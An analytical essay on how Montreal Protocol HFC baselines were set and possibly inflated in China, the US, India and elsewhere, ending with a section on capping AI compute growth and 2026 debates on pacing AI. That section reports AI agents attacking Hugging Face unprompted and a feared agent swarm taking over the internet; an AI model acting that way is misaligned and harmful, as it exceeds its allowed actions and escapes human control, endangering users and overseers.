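China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, a draft quota plan for 2024, put the country's baselines at 1,852 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent for production and 904 million for consumption. The final plan raised each by a million tonnes. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *底部反转且格局优化，制冷剂开启景气复苏周期*, a note from the Chinese broker Guosen Securities, also give the HCFC part of each, which leaves the following split:

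| | Production (million tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average HFC level, 2020–2022 | 1,412 | 607 |
| 65% of HCFC baseline | 441 | 298 |
| Baseline | 1,853 | 905 |

The split of the official totals comes from the broker, and it looks plausible. If 441 million CO2-equivalent tonnes is 65 per cent of the HCFC production baseline, the full baseline is about 678 million. The 296,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 estimated earlier from company quotas would account for 536 million of that, and other HCFCs could make up the rest.

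EIA UK's *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* puts Chinese consumption in 2023 at 769.4 million tonnes, or 85 per cent of the baseline. The headroom was therefore about 136 million tonnes. All of it came from the HCFC part of the baseline, which is more than twice as large. Without that part, the limit would have been 607 million tonnes, and China would have had to cut its 2023 consumption by more than a fifth to meet the freeze.

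EIA says that China can increase its consumption by 15 per cent, but that is 15 per cent of the baseline, or almost 18 per cent of what China consumed in 2023. Even the 2029 limit, at 90 per cent of the baseline, is 45 million tonnes above the 2023 level. If consumption stayed at the 2023 level, China would not have to cut it until 2035, when the limit drops to about 634 million tonnes.

Chinese companies have less room than the country does under the treaty. China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment based 2024 production quotas on each company's average output in the baseline years and held back much of the HCFC part of the baseline. According to Yang and Zhang, the production quotas came to about 1,412 million tonnes, which is the HFC part alone. The ministry says in its explanatory note on the draft plan, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, that it wanted to avoid adding to an oversupply.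 It kept the option of releasing the rest later, for instance to semiconductor makers that use HFC-23. The government therefore controls the headroom under the treaty, and a company can't count on getting any of it.

### Estimating past use: the American baseline

If the baseline year has already passed, companies cannot raise their baseline by producing more, but someone still has to know how much they produced. The treaty lets governments submit "best possible estimates" where they have no actual data. A government that makes such an estimate after the rule is agreed knows what it would gain from a higher figure.

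In 2021 the New Delhi institute CEEW warned that this could inflate HFC baselines. Only 13 of about 50 developed countries had reported HFC data by then, and much of that data was estimated. CEEW's main example was the United States, where EPA had proposed a production baseline of 375 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, 157 million tonnes more than the country's reported output in 2019.

The final figure was higher still. EPA's production allowances for 2022 added up to 344.3 million tonnes, and the limit that year was 90 per cent of the baseline, so the baseline was about 382.6 million tonnes. The same calculation from the consumption allowances gives a baseline of 303.9 million tonnes. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2022) then proposed correcting the consumption baseline with updated data, and the US government's *Phase Down the Production and Consumption of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*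 gives the corrected figure as 302.5 million tonnes, about half a per cent lower. EPA also adjusted the production baseline in June 2023.

CEEW's comparison doesn't show that the baseline was inflated, because a baseline built from HFC output in 2011–2013 and HCFC output in 1989 should differ from 2019 production. The HCFC part explains only some of the gap. Since it is 15 per cent of the HCFC baseline, that baseline would have to exceed a billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent to explain the full 157 million tonnes. That is over half a million tonnes of HCFC-22, which is more than the whole world's HCFC production in 2005, according to EIA's figures.

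So either American HFC production fell substantially between 2011–2013 and 2019, or EPA overestimated the earlier years. A real decline is more likely. The production baseline is 80 million tonnes larger than the consumption baseline, so the United States was a net exporter in the reference years. By 2022 it had become a net importer, with consumption 74 million tonnes above production. American factories could therefore have produced much less while Americans used almost as much HFC as before.

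The baseline comes from the same records that CEEW questioned, so this is not independent proof. In February 2021, two months after Congress passed the law that used 2011–2013 HFC figures, EPA asked for comments on its data for those years. A company could then raise the national limit by finding old production records, and had no reason to report evidence that its figures were too high. But EPA had been collecting HFC data under its greenhouse gas reporting programme, so it did not have to rely only on what companies remembered.

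An error in the production baseline would also have had little effect at first. In 2022, companies left about 161 million tonnes of production allowances unused, almost half the total. They need both production and consumption allowances to make HFCs, and national consumption was within 7 per cent of its limit, so it was the lower consumption baseline that restrained them.

### Soviet figures in today's limits

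The HCFC baselines of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are based on data from 1989, when all five were Soviet republics. A quarter of each HCFC baseline counts toward the country's HFC baseline, so their HFC limits depend partly on Soviet records.

Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because UNEP kept countries' reports confidential. An error in the HCFC figures would matter more today than one in the CFC figures. If the 1989 figure is wrong by 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, the HFC baseline is wrong by 4.5 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The same error in CFC-12 would shift the baseline by less than a million tonnes. CFC-12 has about six times the warming effect, but only 2.8 per cent of the CFC figure counts.

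The HFC figures for 2011–2013 also have gaps. Belarus still had no system for counting HFC trade in 2016, so it could only reconstruct its figures for those years. During those years, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia also shared a customs territory. Armenia, a developing country that later joined them in the Eurasian Economic Union, has told the treaty's Implementation Committee that it lacks customs data on legal imports from the union. When an importer doesn't record a shipment, its reported consumption is too low, and if the exporter doesn't record it either, the exporter's reported consumption is too high.

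Some of the group still report late. Tajikistan was one of seven countries that had not submitted their 2023 data when the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee met after the September 2024 deadline.

### How a country revises its baseline

A country that finds a mistake in its baseline data applies for a correction to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten countries that reviews compliance. The committee examines the request with the Ozone Secretariat and the treaty's fund, and the meeting of all the parties makes the final decision. The country must explain why the old figures were wrong and how it arrived at the new ones. It must also support the new figures with documents such as import licences, customs or shipping records, invoices, and records from its trading partners.

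The committee had eleven requests concerning HFCs before it in July 2025. Most came from countries that had surveyed their importers while preparing their HFC plans and discovered gas that customs had missed or recorded as something else. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Conclusions, recommendations and draft decision adopted by the Implementation Committee* lists the old and new figures for the requests it supported. For five of these countries, the HFC part of the baseline changed as follows:

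| Country | Old average (tonnes CO2-equivalent) | New average | Increase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 9,458,678 | 19,257,305 | 104% | Invoices for all the changes |
| Vanuatu | 14,402 | 17,449 | 21% | Licences, invoices and import statements from some importers |
| Marshall Islands | 6,130 | 11,231 | 83% | Import statements |
| Nauru | 992 | 2,166 | 118% | Invoices and import statements |
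| Tuvalu | 272 | 714 | 162% | Survey answers and a letter from the government |

Nigeria's revision is by far the largest. Its licensing system began only in January 2021, and customs had no separate codes for HFCs. The new figures raise its baseline by 9.8 million tonnes, which adds about 161 million tonnes to its allowance through 2044. To get the same increase by overproducing, a country would have to make 29 million extra tonnes during the baseline years. Finding old invoices costs much less, so the committee has good reason to check them carefully.

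The committee was more lenient with the small islands. One of Tuvalu's importers had gone out of business, and an earthquake had destroyed some companies' records in Vanuatu. The committee accepted letters from both governments expressing confidence in their data. This seems reasonable because the quantities are small. Tuvalu's new average equals half a tonne of HFC-134a.

Armenia got no such allowance. It wanted to change its figure for a single year by 249 tonnes but produced one invoice, for 33 tonnes, and the committee asked for more evidence. Guinea had invoices for about 90 per cent of its 2020 figure but only half of its 2021 and 2022 figures, and the committee asked it for more evidence too. Guinea later obtained a revised baseline, according to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). By July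 2026 Armenia was asking again for a revision, along with Belize, Mali, Somalia and South Africa.

Countries have less reason to correct mistakes that benefit them. When the committee asked the Cook Islands for more evidence of its swapped digits, the country withdrew its request and kept the higher baseline. Guinea had agreed to lower its HCFC baseline but had not submitted the request by July 2025. These are only two small cases, but they suggest that the corrections that reach the parties will tend to raise limits. A higher baseline can also bring in money, because the fund uses baseline data to decide how much to pay for a country's projects.

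Revising a baseline can turn an apparent breach into compliance. Morocco and Bosnia and Herzegovina both seemed to exceed their limits until the parties revised their baselines. Such a revision can be legitimate. If a country starts counting its imports properly only after the baseline years, its consumption appears to jump even if it hasn't changed. Using the better method for both periods removes the false increase, if the evidence for the earlier years is good enough.

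Some countries had reported HFC data voluntarily before ratifying the Kigali Amendment, then submitted different figures afterwards without going through the procedure. In 2025 the committee decided that the voluntarily reported data would count as official, so a country that wants to change them now has to supply evidence like any other country.

### Baselines from the pandemic years

The first Group 1 baseline year, 2020, was also the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. A country whose imports collapsed that year and recovered slowly would have a low baseline even if it had counted every tonne correctly, because averaging three years helps little when all three are abnormal.

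How much this harms a country depends on the HCFC part of its baseline. Suppose two countries normally use 100 tonnes of HFCs a year, but each used 70, 80 and 95 tonnes in 2020–2022, an average of about 82. If the first has an HCFC baseline of 40 tonnes, that adds 26 tonnes to its limit, which comes to about 108, and it can return to normal use. If the second has an HCFC baseline of 10 tonnes, its limit is about 88, and it has to keep its use 12 per cent below normal as soon as the freeze begins.

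In *Decision XXXIV/13*, the parties invited Group 1 countries that feared missing the 2024 freeze for this reason to submit their 2022 data early, by May 2023. They also asked the Ozone Secretariat to list these countries' baseline-year figures alongside their 2018 and 2019 consumption, where it had the data. A later decision lets the committee defer judging compliance for certain countries. The committee has done so for Saint Lucia, though the low baseline stands in the meantime.

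Missing records can look like a pandemic slump in the data. Nigeria first reported 2.6 million tonnes for 2020 and 17.4 million for 2022, which might have suggested a severe slump followed by a recovery. With the missing invoices included, the figures are 13.3 million and 24.6 million, so consumption in 2020 was a little over half the 2022 level instead of 15 per cent of it.

### What inspectors and air measurements can check

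China's ministry sent third-party inspectors and technical experts to check the 2020–2022 data of every HFC producer in the country. Only companies with verified output in those years received ordinary production quotas, and a plant that started later has to obtain quota from others. Companies have a reason to want strict checks on their competitors, since one company's false claim would take quota from the rest, but they have less reason to object to an error that raises the national baseline for all of them.

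The Ozone Secretariat can compare exporters' and importers' reports of traded gas. Exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of the exports they reported for 2024, while importers named the source for only 72 per cent of imports. A country with poor customs records may therefore be able to fill in some of its missing import data from its suppliers' reports. This does not help with gas that a country makes and sells at home.

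Scientists can also estimate emissions from the concentration of HFCs in the air, using wind patterns to work out where the gas came from. EIA UK reports that Xiaoyi Hu and colleagues estimated China's 2022 emissions of HFC-125, HFC-134a and HFC-143a at 206.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Their data included measurements from Changdao, a station that covers northern China, where most of the country's fluorochemical industry is.

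That is about a third of China's average HFC consumption in 2020–2022, but the difference doesn't indicate false reporting. The study left out HFC-32, a common air-conditioning gas, and most refrigerant leaks out years after a factory makes it, some of it in other countries. Chinese companies sold 157 million household air conditioners in 2023, of which 66 million went abroad, according to Yang and Zhang. The gas inside those exports counts as Chinese consumption under the treaty, because the treaty's export figures cover only gas shipped in bulk.

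Air measurements are therefore a poor test of whether a country inflated its baseline. Suppose a country that emits 200 million tonnes a year made an extra 30 million tonnes over its three baseline years, raising its baseline by 10 million. If all of the extra gas went into equipment that leaks 10 per cent a year, emissions would rise by at most 3 million tonnes a year, or 1.5 per cent. Ordinary variation in leaks could easily hide that rise, and gas in a sealed storage tank would not be detected at all. If the country had only invented the 30 million tonnes on paper, scientists would have to detect that emissions were at most 3 million tonnes a year lower than its reports implied.

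The measurements are better at exposing large errors that last for years. If a country emitted more of a gas than its reported consumption and its old equipment could supply, it must have had an unreported source. Measurements can also correct broad assumptions about use. *Global and European HFC reported emissions*, from a fluorocarbon industry group, describes how scientists revised their global HFC scenarios in 2022 using concentrations measured through 2020. The measurements pointed to less HFC use in industrial and commercial refrigeration than the scientists had assumed.

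Monitoring coverage is still thin in many regions. In 2026 the treaty's fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to keep three planned stations running. New stations can improve future emissions estimates, but they cannot measure the air of 2020–2022.

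## Whether production rose in the HFC baseline years

At the end of 2022, Chinese companies were selling HFC-32 (R-32 in the trade) for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne, although it cost them about 18,000 yuan to make. These figures come from Li Xiaoping (2023), *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times based on interviews with producers. People in the industry joked that they had been losing money on every tonne for three years.

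The companies told Li that they were selling at a loss to get quota. Juhua, China's largest refrigerant maker, said that it had sacrificed profit and would get the largest quota however the government divided the total. Sanmei, a competitor, asked why anyone would keep selling at a loss in 2023, when sales would no longer affect quotas. A third company, Yonghe, had stopped making HFC-32 in November or early December 2022 because it reckoned that its sales up to then would earn it about as much quota as it needed.

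Companies that have lost money have a reason to tell investors that they accepted the losses to get quota, because otherwise they would have to admit that they built too many factories. But Yonghe's behavior fits the quota explanation well, since it was willing to make gas at a loss while it still needed quota and stopped when it thought it had enough.

### Prices and profits by year

Juhua sold 45.67 per cent more HFCs to outside customers in 2020 than in 2019, but at prices that were 31.91 per cent lower, so its revenue from those sales fell by about 1 per cent. Between 2019 and 2020, net profit fell from 646 million to 222 million yuan at Sanmei and from 139 million to 102 million yuan at Yonghe.

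Wang Liang and Wang Haitao (2023) give figures for a longer period in *第三代制冷剂配额锁定基期结束，行业拐点临近*, a note from the Chinese broker Pacific Securities:

| Year | Average price of HFC-134a (yuan per tonne) | Sanmei's gross margin on refrigerants | Juhua's net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 31,929 | 41.6% | – |
| 2019 | 26,297 | 29.5% | 899 |
| 2020 | 17,365 | 8.9% | 95 |
| 2021 | 25,730 | 25.1% | 1,109 |

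(Juhua's 2019 profit comes from Li.)

The "three years of losses" apply to HFC-32, whose average margin was mostly negative from the end of 2020, and not to the companies as a whole. Juhua earned more in 2021 than in 2019, largely because prices for its other chemicals rose, and those profits helped it keep selling HFC-32 cheaply. HFC-134a, the main refrigerant for cars, had almost returned to its 2019 price by 2021.

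Prices also began to fall in 2019, before the baseline years. Companies may have wanted to win customers before their sales started to count towards quotas, but a surplus of factories would have lowered prices too. A year of low margins is not by itself evidence that companies were fighting over quota, because Sanmei's refrigerant margin was as low as 8.5 per cent in 2015, the year before the Kigali Amendment, and rose above 40 per cent in 2017.

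The losses on HFC-32 are harder to explain as an ordinary slump. In a slump, a company keeps selling as long as the price covers the extra cost of making each tonne. Wang and Wang put raw materials at more than 70 per cent of the total cost of similar refrigerants, which would be at least 12,600 yuan for a tonne of HFC-32. The price of 12,000 to 14,000 yuan barely covered the materials, leaving little or nothing for energy and transport. Most companies would shut down at that price unless they expected some other benefit.

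### Half the capacity stood idle

Li's figures for the three main HFCs show how far capacity had outgrown sales:

| Gas | Capacity, September 2022 (tonnes a year) | Output, 2021 (tonnes) | Output as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 502,000 | 244,000 | 49% |
| HFC-125 | 342,000 | 157,000 | 46% |
| HFC-134a | 335,000 | 151,000 | 45% |

Juhua began expanding its HFC plants in 2016, the year of the Kigali Amendment, and brought the most new capacity into operation in 2020, the first baseline year. The timing suggests that Juhua may have expanded to raise its production in the baseline years, but refrigerants were also very profitable in 2017 and 2018, so it would have wanted to expand anyway.

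The idle capacity suggests that the race had a limit. If companies had been willing to make gas that nobody would buy, their plants would have run much closer to full capacity. They seem instead to have competed for customers, so much of what one company gained came at the expense of others. According to Wang and Wang, Juhua had 24 per cent of China's HFC-32 capacity at the end of 2021 but 44 per cent of that year's output, so it ran its plants at about 90 per cent of capacity while the other companies averaged about 35 per cent. Figures for the smaller companies are less reliable. The note's market shares imply that Sanmei made about 14,000 tonnes of HFC-32 in 2021, but its table of Sanmei's products gives 26,452.

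The output figures are also not enough to reconstruct China's baseline. Weighted by warming effect, 2021 output of the three gases was about 930 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, while the average HFC production in the official baseline is 1,412 million. Other HFCs, such as HFC-143a, make up some of the difference, but the industry database behind these figures may also have missed some output.

### When companies knew that output would count

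Companies had known since October 2016 that output in 2020–2022 would determine China's national limit, but not for certain how the government would divide it. The amendment took effect for China only on 15 September 2021, more than halfway through the baseline years, and in January 2023 Yonghe was still saying that the final quotas had not been set.

Companies had a precedent, since China had been giving them production quotas for HCFCs since 2013. Li writes that the industry expected quotas to follow sales. This was close to right, because the ministry based the 2024 quotas on each company's average output in the baseline years.

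The losses turned out to be a very good investment. In January 2026 the chairman of SRF, an Indian refrigerant maker, put the Chinese price of HFC-32 at roughly $7 a kilogram, in SRF's *Q3 & 9M FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about 49,000 yuan a tonne, almost four times the price at the end of 2022. The return on an extra tonne can be estimated as follows:

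- Loss on one extra tonne in 2022: about 5,000 yuan
- Extra quota from that tonne: one-third of a tonne a year
- Profit per tonne in January 2026, if the cost is still 18,000 yuan: about 31,000 yuan
- Profit on the extra quota: about 10,000 yuan a year

At that price, a company would earn twice what it had lost, every year. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2020, and the price is high partly because the quotas restrict supply. HCFC quotas had not brought quick profits. By Wang and Wang's figures, Sanmei's refrigerant margin fell from 22.6 per cent in 2013, when those quotas began, to 8.5 per cent in 2015.

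### China's halt to new capacity

From 1 January 2022, China allowed no new production capacity for five HFCs, including the three in the table above. By then, two of the three baseline years had passed, and some plants that companies had started earlier were still opening. Juhua, for instance, was due to add 20,000 tonnes of HFC-134a capacity in June 2022.

The halt would have had little effect on total output even if it had come a year earlier. Chinese companies could already make about twice as much as they sold, so any of them could raise output by running existing plants harder. To prevent a race in 2022, the government would have had to limit production directly or announce that that year's output would not count toward company quotas. The halt did protect companies that already had factories, since no newcomer could compete with them for a share.

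### Other reasons for output to grow

HFC-32 was replacing older refrigerants in air conditioners during the same years, as China cut its total HCFC production quota from 426,400 tonnes in 2013 to 292,800 in 2022. Wang and Wang report that HFC-32's share of the refrigerant in room air conditioners rose from 39.2 per cent in 2019 to 54.2 per cent in 2020 and 59 per cent in 2021. If the total amount of refrigerant had stayed the same, use of HFC-32 in these machines would have risen by 38 per cent in 2020.

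This could explain most of the growth in HFC-32 output, but not why producers sold it below cost. Producers do not normally have to do that when demand rises sharply. They did here because they had built even more capacity than the switch required.

Other demand was mixed. Growth in China's output of air conditioners had slowed, and Juhua told Li that the pandemic had held back normal demand for three years. Use of HFC-134a in cars rose by 12 per cent in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2021, according to Wang and Wang's figures. New car sales fell in spring 2022, but the number of cars on the road kept growing, and about a fifth of car air conditioners need repair each year.

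Raw materials became much more expensive in 2021, which pushed up refrigerant prices in the second half of the year. So the price recovery doesn't mean that competition for quota had eased.

#### Exports and stockpiling

China exported most of the HFCs it produced in the baseline years. Production averaged 1,412 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year and consumption averaged 607 million, so net exports were about 805 million, or 57 per cent of production. Foreign buyers therefore influenced China's production baseline more than Chinese air-conditioner makers did.

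Some of those buyers had reasons to stockpile. US limits on HFCs began in 2022, so an importer could bring in unlimited amounts in 2021 and sell them later. Developed countries also faced a large cut in 2024. Any stockpiling would have raised China's production baseline even if no Chinese company had been thinking about quotas. Very low prices would have made stockpiling more attractive, so some of the extra production may have been stored abroad.

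Cheap Chinese gas could also have raised the baselines of other Group 1 countries, because imports count as consumption. India, whose baseline years came later, responded with an anti-dumping duty, a tax on imports sold at unfairly low prices. In January 2026, SRF's chairman said that the duty on HFC-32 had been in place for three years. He added that China used to export a lot between October and December, but that almost none had reached India in the previous three months.

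Separating these causes would require data on China's exports by gas and destination, and on the stocks that producers and importers held at the end of each year. If foreign stocks rose sharply in 2020–2022, the baseline includes much gas that nobody needed at the time.

### The peak in 2022

HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last of Group 1's baseline years. UNEP calls the decline "a significant achievement" and points out that it began well before these countries had to reduce anything. But output would also have peaked in 2022 if companies had been making extra gas to get larger quotas and then stopped.

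UNEP's account of the treaty's fund makes it less likely that policy caused the decline. The fund first paid for reporting systems, rules and training, and only later for converting factories. It opened its $100 million programme for more efficient equipment in May 2024, more than a year after the decline began. Governments and companies could have acted without the fund, but few developing countries had strong HFC limits in 2023.

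A change in the mix of gases is a better alternative explanation. In CO2-equivalent, a tonne of HFC-32 counts for about a third as much as a tonne of R-410A, the blend it often replaces. If manufacturers switched quickly enough, the CO2-equivalent total could fall while the number of air conditioners rose. This would be a real climate benefit, although cost and efficiency may have driven the switch as much as the treaty did.

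#### How large was the drop?

World production peaked a year later, in 2023. If the same countries were reporting in both years, production in developed countries must have risen in 2023 by more than it fell in developing countries. The developing countries' decline was therefore probably modest at first, which is evidence against a very large amount of extra production in 2022. This evidence is not conclusive, because countries start reporting HFC data after they ratify the amendment, so the world total can rise just because more countries are reporting.

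China's consumption points the other way. It averaged 607 million tonnes in 2020–2022, and EIA UK's figure for 2023 is 769.4 million. If China's consumption peaked in 2022 like that of developing countries as a whole, it was at least 769 million that year. The average for 2020 and 2021 can then have been no more than 526 million:

(3 × 607 − 769) ÷ 2 = 526

So consumption would have been at least 46 per cent higher in 2022 than in the two years before, when the largest producer thought demand was weak in 2022. One would expect such a rise if companies made a last push for quota. Unsold gas counts as consumption, so a fall in exports could also have contributed.

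However, consumption was still very high in 2023, when extra output no longer earned any quota. Demand may really have grown, or companies may have been stockpiling again, since gas made in 2023 did not need quota and would be worth more once the limits began in 2024. The possible stockpiling makes 2023 a poor year for measuring normal demand.

Better data would help to tell the explanations apart:

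| Data | If a race for quota ended in 2022 | If countries were switching to better gases |
|---|---|---|
| China's monthly output around January 2023 | Sudden drop | Gradual change |
| Mix of gases | Similar mix, fewer tonnes | More HFC-32, less HFC-125 |
| Stocks at producers and importers | High at the end of 2022 | Little change |
| HFC use in new equipment in 2023 | Steady or rising | Falling in CO2-equivalent |

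Answering this question would also require a trend from 2015 to 2019, because a peak in 2022 means little unless output rose above that trend. China's figures for 2024 and 2025 are less useful, since quotas limited production in both years.

### Indian producers in 2024–2026

India's largest producers have spoken openly about their aims for the country's last baseline year, which ends on 31 December 2026. On a call in January 2026, an analyst asked SRF's chairman, Ashish Bharat Ram, about the company's HFC-32 capacity, which the analyst believed was 27,000 to 28,000 tonnes. The chairman declined to answer because creating a baseline was an important part of SRF's strategy. He later said that "we have to maximize production this year".

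SRF was not selling at a loss to do this. It had just had a record quarter for refrigerants, and its HFC plants were already running at full capacity. Bharat Ram attributed high world prices to China's quotas. At these prices, SRF would have wanted to make as much as it could even without a baseline, so its stated strategy may have added very little to its output.

China's HFC freeze began in 2024, which was also the first of India's baseline years. By restricting Chinese supply, the treaty made HFCs more profitable to produce in India just as Indian output began to count toward the country's baseline. India's baseline will probably be higher as a result, even if no Indian company produced any HFCs to gain quota.

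#### New factories

Bharat Ram estimated that India used only 17,000 to 18,000 tonnes of HFC-32 a year and said capacity was already much larger. He also thought adding more made no sense. He believed a company without output in 2024–2026 would get no quota from 2028, so a new plant could sell freely only in 2027.

Other companies were building anyway:

| Company | New HFC-32 capacity (tonnes a year) | Progress |
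|---|---|---|
| Chemplast Sanmar | 40,000 | Environmental clearance in June 2025 |
| Tanfac | 20,000 | Expected to start in October–December 2026 |
| Navin Fluorine | Up to 15,000 | Expected to start in October–December 2026 |
| Stallion India | 10,000 | Environmental clearance in December 2025 |

The Chemplast figure comes from the Indian Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Proposed Difluoromethane (R-32) Manufacturing Unit* (2025), which puts the cost at 12 billion rupees. The Stallion figure comes from Machinist's *Stallion India Fluorochemicals receives environmental clearance for R-32 plant in Rajasthan* (2025). An analyst on the SRF call described Tanfac's plans. The start date for Navin's plant comes from PL India's *Navin Fluorine International (NFIL IN)* (2026), a broker's note.

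If all four companies finish their plants, they will add 85,000 tonnes of capacity, almost five times what SRF estimates India currently uses. The treaty's 1 January 2024 cut-off for funding new capacity in Group 2 countries does not seem to have deterred anyone.

According to a transcript published by FinancialReports, Navin wanted the plant because it expected world supply of HFC-32 to remain tight and demand to grow in India and abroad. It also wanted to use its "available entitlement" under the treaty, which suggests that it expected to receive more quota than its existing plants could use.

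The plant is starting too late to raise the baseline by much. If it runs at full capacity from 1 October, it will make 3,750 tonnes in 2026, which adds 1,250 tonnes to the three-year average, or one-twelfth of the plant's annual capacity. A company building only to enlarge its baseline would have started much sooner.

High prices are probably enough to explain the investment. Navin's board approved 2.365 billion rupees for the plant, or about $26 million at 90 rupees to the dollar. At $7 a kilogram, 15,000 tonnes of HFC-32 would sell for $105 million. Even if most of that went on materials and other expenses, the plant could earn back much of its cost in 2027, before any limit applies.

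SRF also changed its plans after January, when its chairman said it could add no more HFC capacity. In its results call for the year to March 2026, it said it was making "incremental capacity enhancements" in line with its potential quota, according to a preliminary transcript from AlphaStreet. Small improvements to existing plants can take effect quickly, so they could still raise output in 2026.

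#### The ministry's order of April 2026

India's environment ministry set a deadline for new HFC plants on 1 April 2026. Companies need the ministry's approval, or that of a state authority, before they can build one. The order, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Restriction for production of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) while granting environmental clearance* (2026), tells these authorities to apply three rules to plants that make HFCs for controlled uses:

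- they may not approve new capacity after 31 December 2027;
- capacity that they have already approved may not start producing after that date;
- a company that applies now must promise to start production by then.

The rules do not apply to plants that make HFCs only as a raw material for other chemicals.

The deadline in India's order falls a year after the last of the three baseline years, so a plant may open in 2027 even though it would add nothing to the national baseline. China's halt came with one baseline year left. Neither measure limited output from existing plants.

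The order may also start a new race to add capacity. The future system for permitting production will take into account the capacity of plants operating on 1 January 2028. Capacity may be only one factor in setting quotas, but this gives companies a reason to have a plant running by that day, even if they made nothing in 2024–2026.

Suppose two existing producers each make 30,000 tonnes of HFC-32 a year at full capacity, and a newcomer opens a 20,000-tonne plant in 2027. The government has 60,000 tonnes of quota to divide:

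| Rule for dividing quota | Each existing producer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| By output in 2024–2026 | 30,000 | 0 |
| By capacity on 1 January 2028 | 22,500 | 15,000 |

SRF's chairman expected something like the first row. He also pointed out that approval to build a plant is separate from the right to produce under the treaty. The order supports this, since it requires new plants to obey any production limits the government later sets.

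India's government could avoid taking quota from existing producers by giving newcomers some of the HCFC part of its baseline. China held back most of the HCFC part of its own baseline. If India distributes this part according to capacity, companies like Navin will get quota for the plants they built late.

### Company rivalry and national strategy

There is strong evidence that Chinese companies competed for quota. They said so, they sold HFC-32 for little more than the cost of its materials, and one of them stopped competing when it thought it had secured enough quota. The evidence that the Chinese government wanted a larger national baseline is much weaker.

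A government with that aim would have encouraged companies to make gases with a strong warming effect, because the treaty's baseline is measured in CO2-equivalent. But producers and brokers describe in most detail a fight over HFC-32, which adds less to the baseline per tonne than either of the other main HFCs. Companies wanted it because air-conditioner makers were switching to it. The government also stopped new capacity in the last baseline year, and later withheld much of the quota the treaty allowed it to issue.

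The same output counted toward both a company's quota and the national total, so companies could inflate China's baseline even if they cared only about their own share.

How much they inflated it depends mainly on HFC-125. HFC-32 output in 2021 was worth about 165 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and HFC-125 output about 550 million. If companies made a fifth of each gas only to win quota, the effect on China's average HFC production would be:

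- HFC-32: 33 million tonnes, or 2.3 per cent
- HFC-125: 110 million tonnes, or 7.8 per cent

The figure of a fifth is only an assumption, and the evidence of below-cost selling is much better for HFC-32. Half the capacity was idle and much of the competition was over existing customers, so inflation of a few per cent seems more likely than a quarter or more. The main reason to think it could have been higher is the apparent jump in China's consumption in 2022.

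The evidence from India so far supports a weaker conclusion. SRF clearly wanted a large baseline, but prices were high enough that it would have run its plants at full capacity anyway. If Navin and Tanfac both open their plants on 1 October and run them at full capacity, they will together add about 2 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent to India's baseline. The ministry's order does not look like an attempt to raise the baseline, because it gave companies until the end of 2027 to start producing, but only output before the end of 2026 counts.

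Output from India's older plants in 2027 will be a useful test, because 2027 falls after the baseline years but before the freeze. If those plants cut production while prices remain high, they were probably producing extra in 2026 to win quota.

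## What a cap on AI compute growth would measure

A compute growth cap is a rule that lets AI compute rise by no more than a set factor each year from a reference level:

limit after n years = reference level × factorⁿ

With a factor of 1.5, a company that starts at 100 units is allowed 150 after one year and 225 after two. The reference level is the cap's baseline, so any error in it carries over to every later limit.

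"Compute" can mean the hardware that runs AI systems or the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* uses it for both. A cap has to specify which it limits.

### Why some people want to slow AI down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

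Others want to stop AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that might hold AI back for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

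American and Chinese responses to such ideas have been hostile. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. China's Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global AI governance.

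The most common objection is that a country that slows down alone will lose its lead. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates about a year, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that they would slow down too. The group still favours acting alone, since the United States could speed up again if China came close.

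Amodei rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely.

### What the proposals limit

Neither of the best-known 2026 calls to pace AI development proposes a compute cap. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. As thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*,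 they ask for preparation, not a change of pace now.

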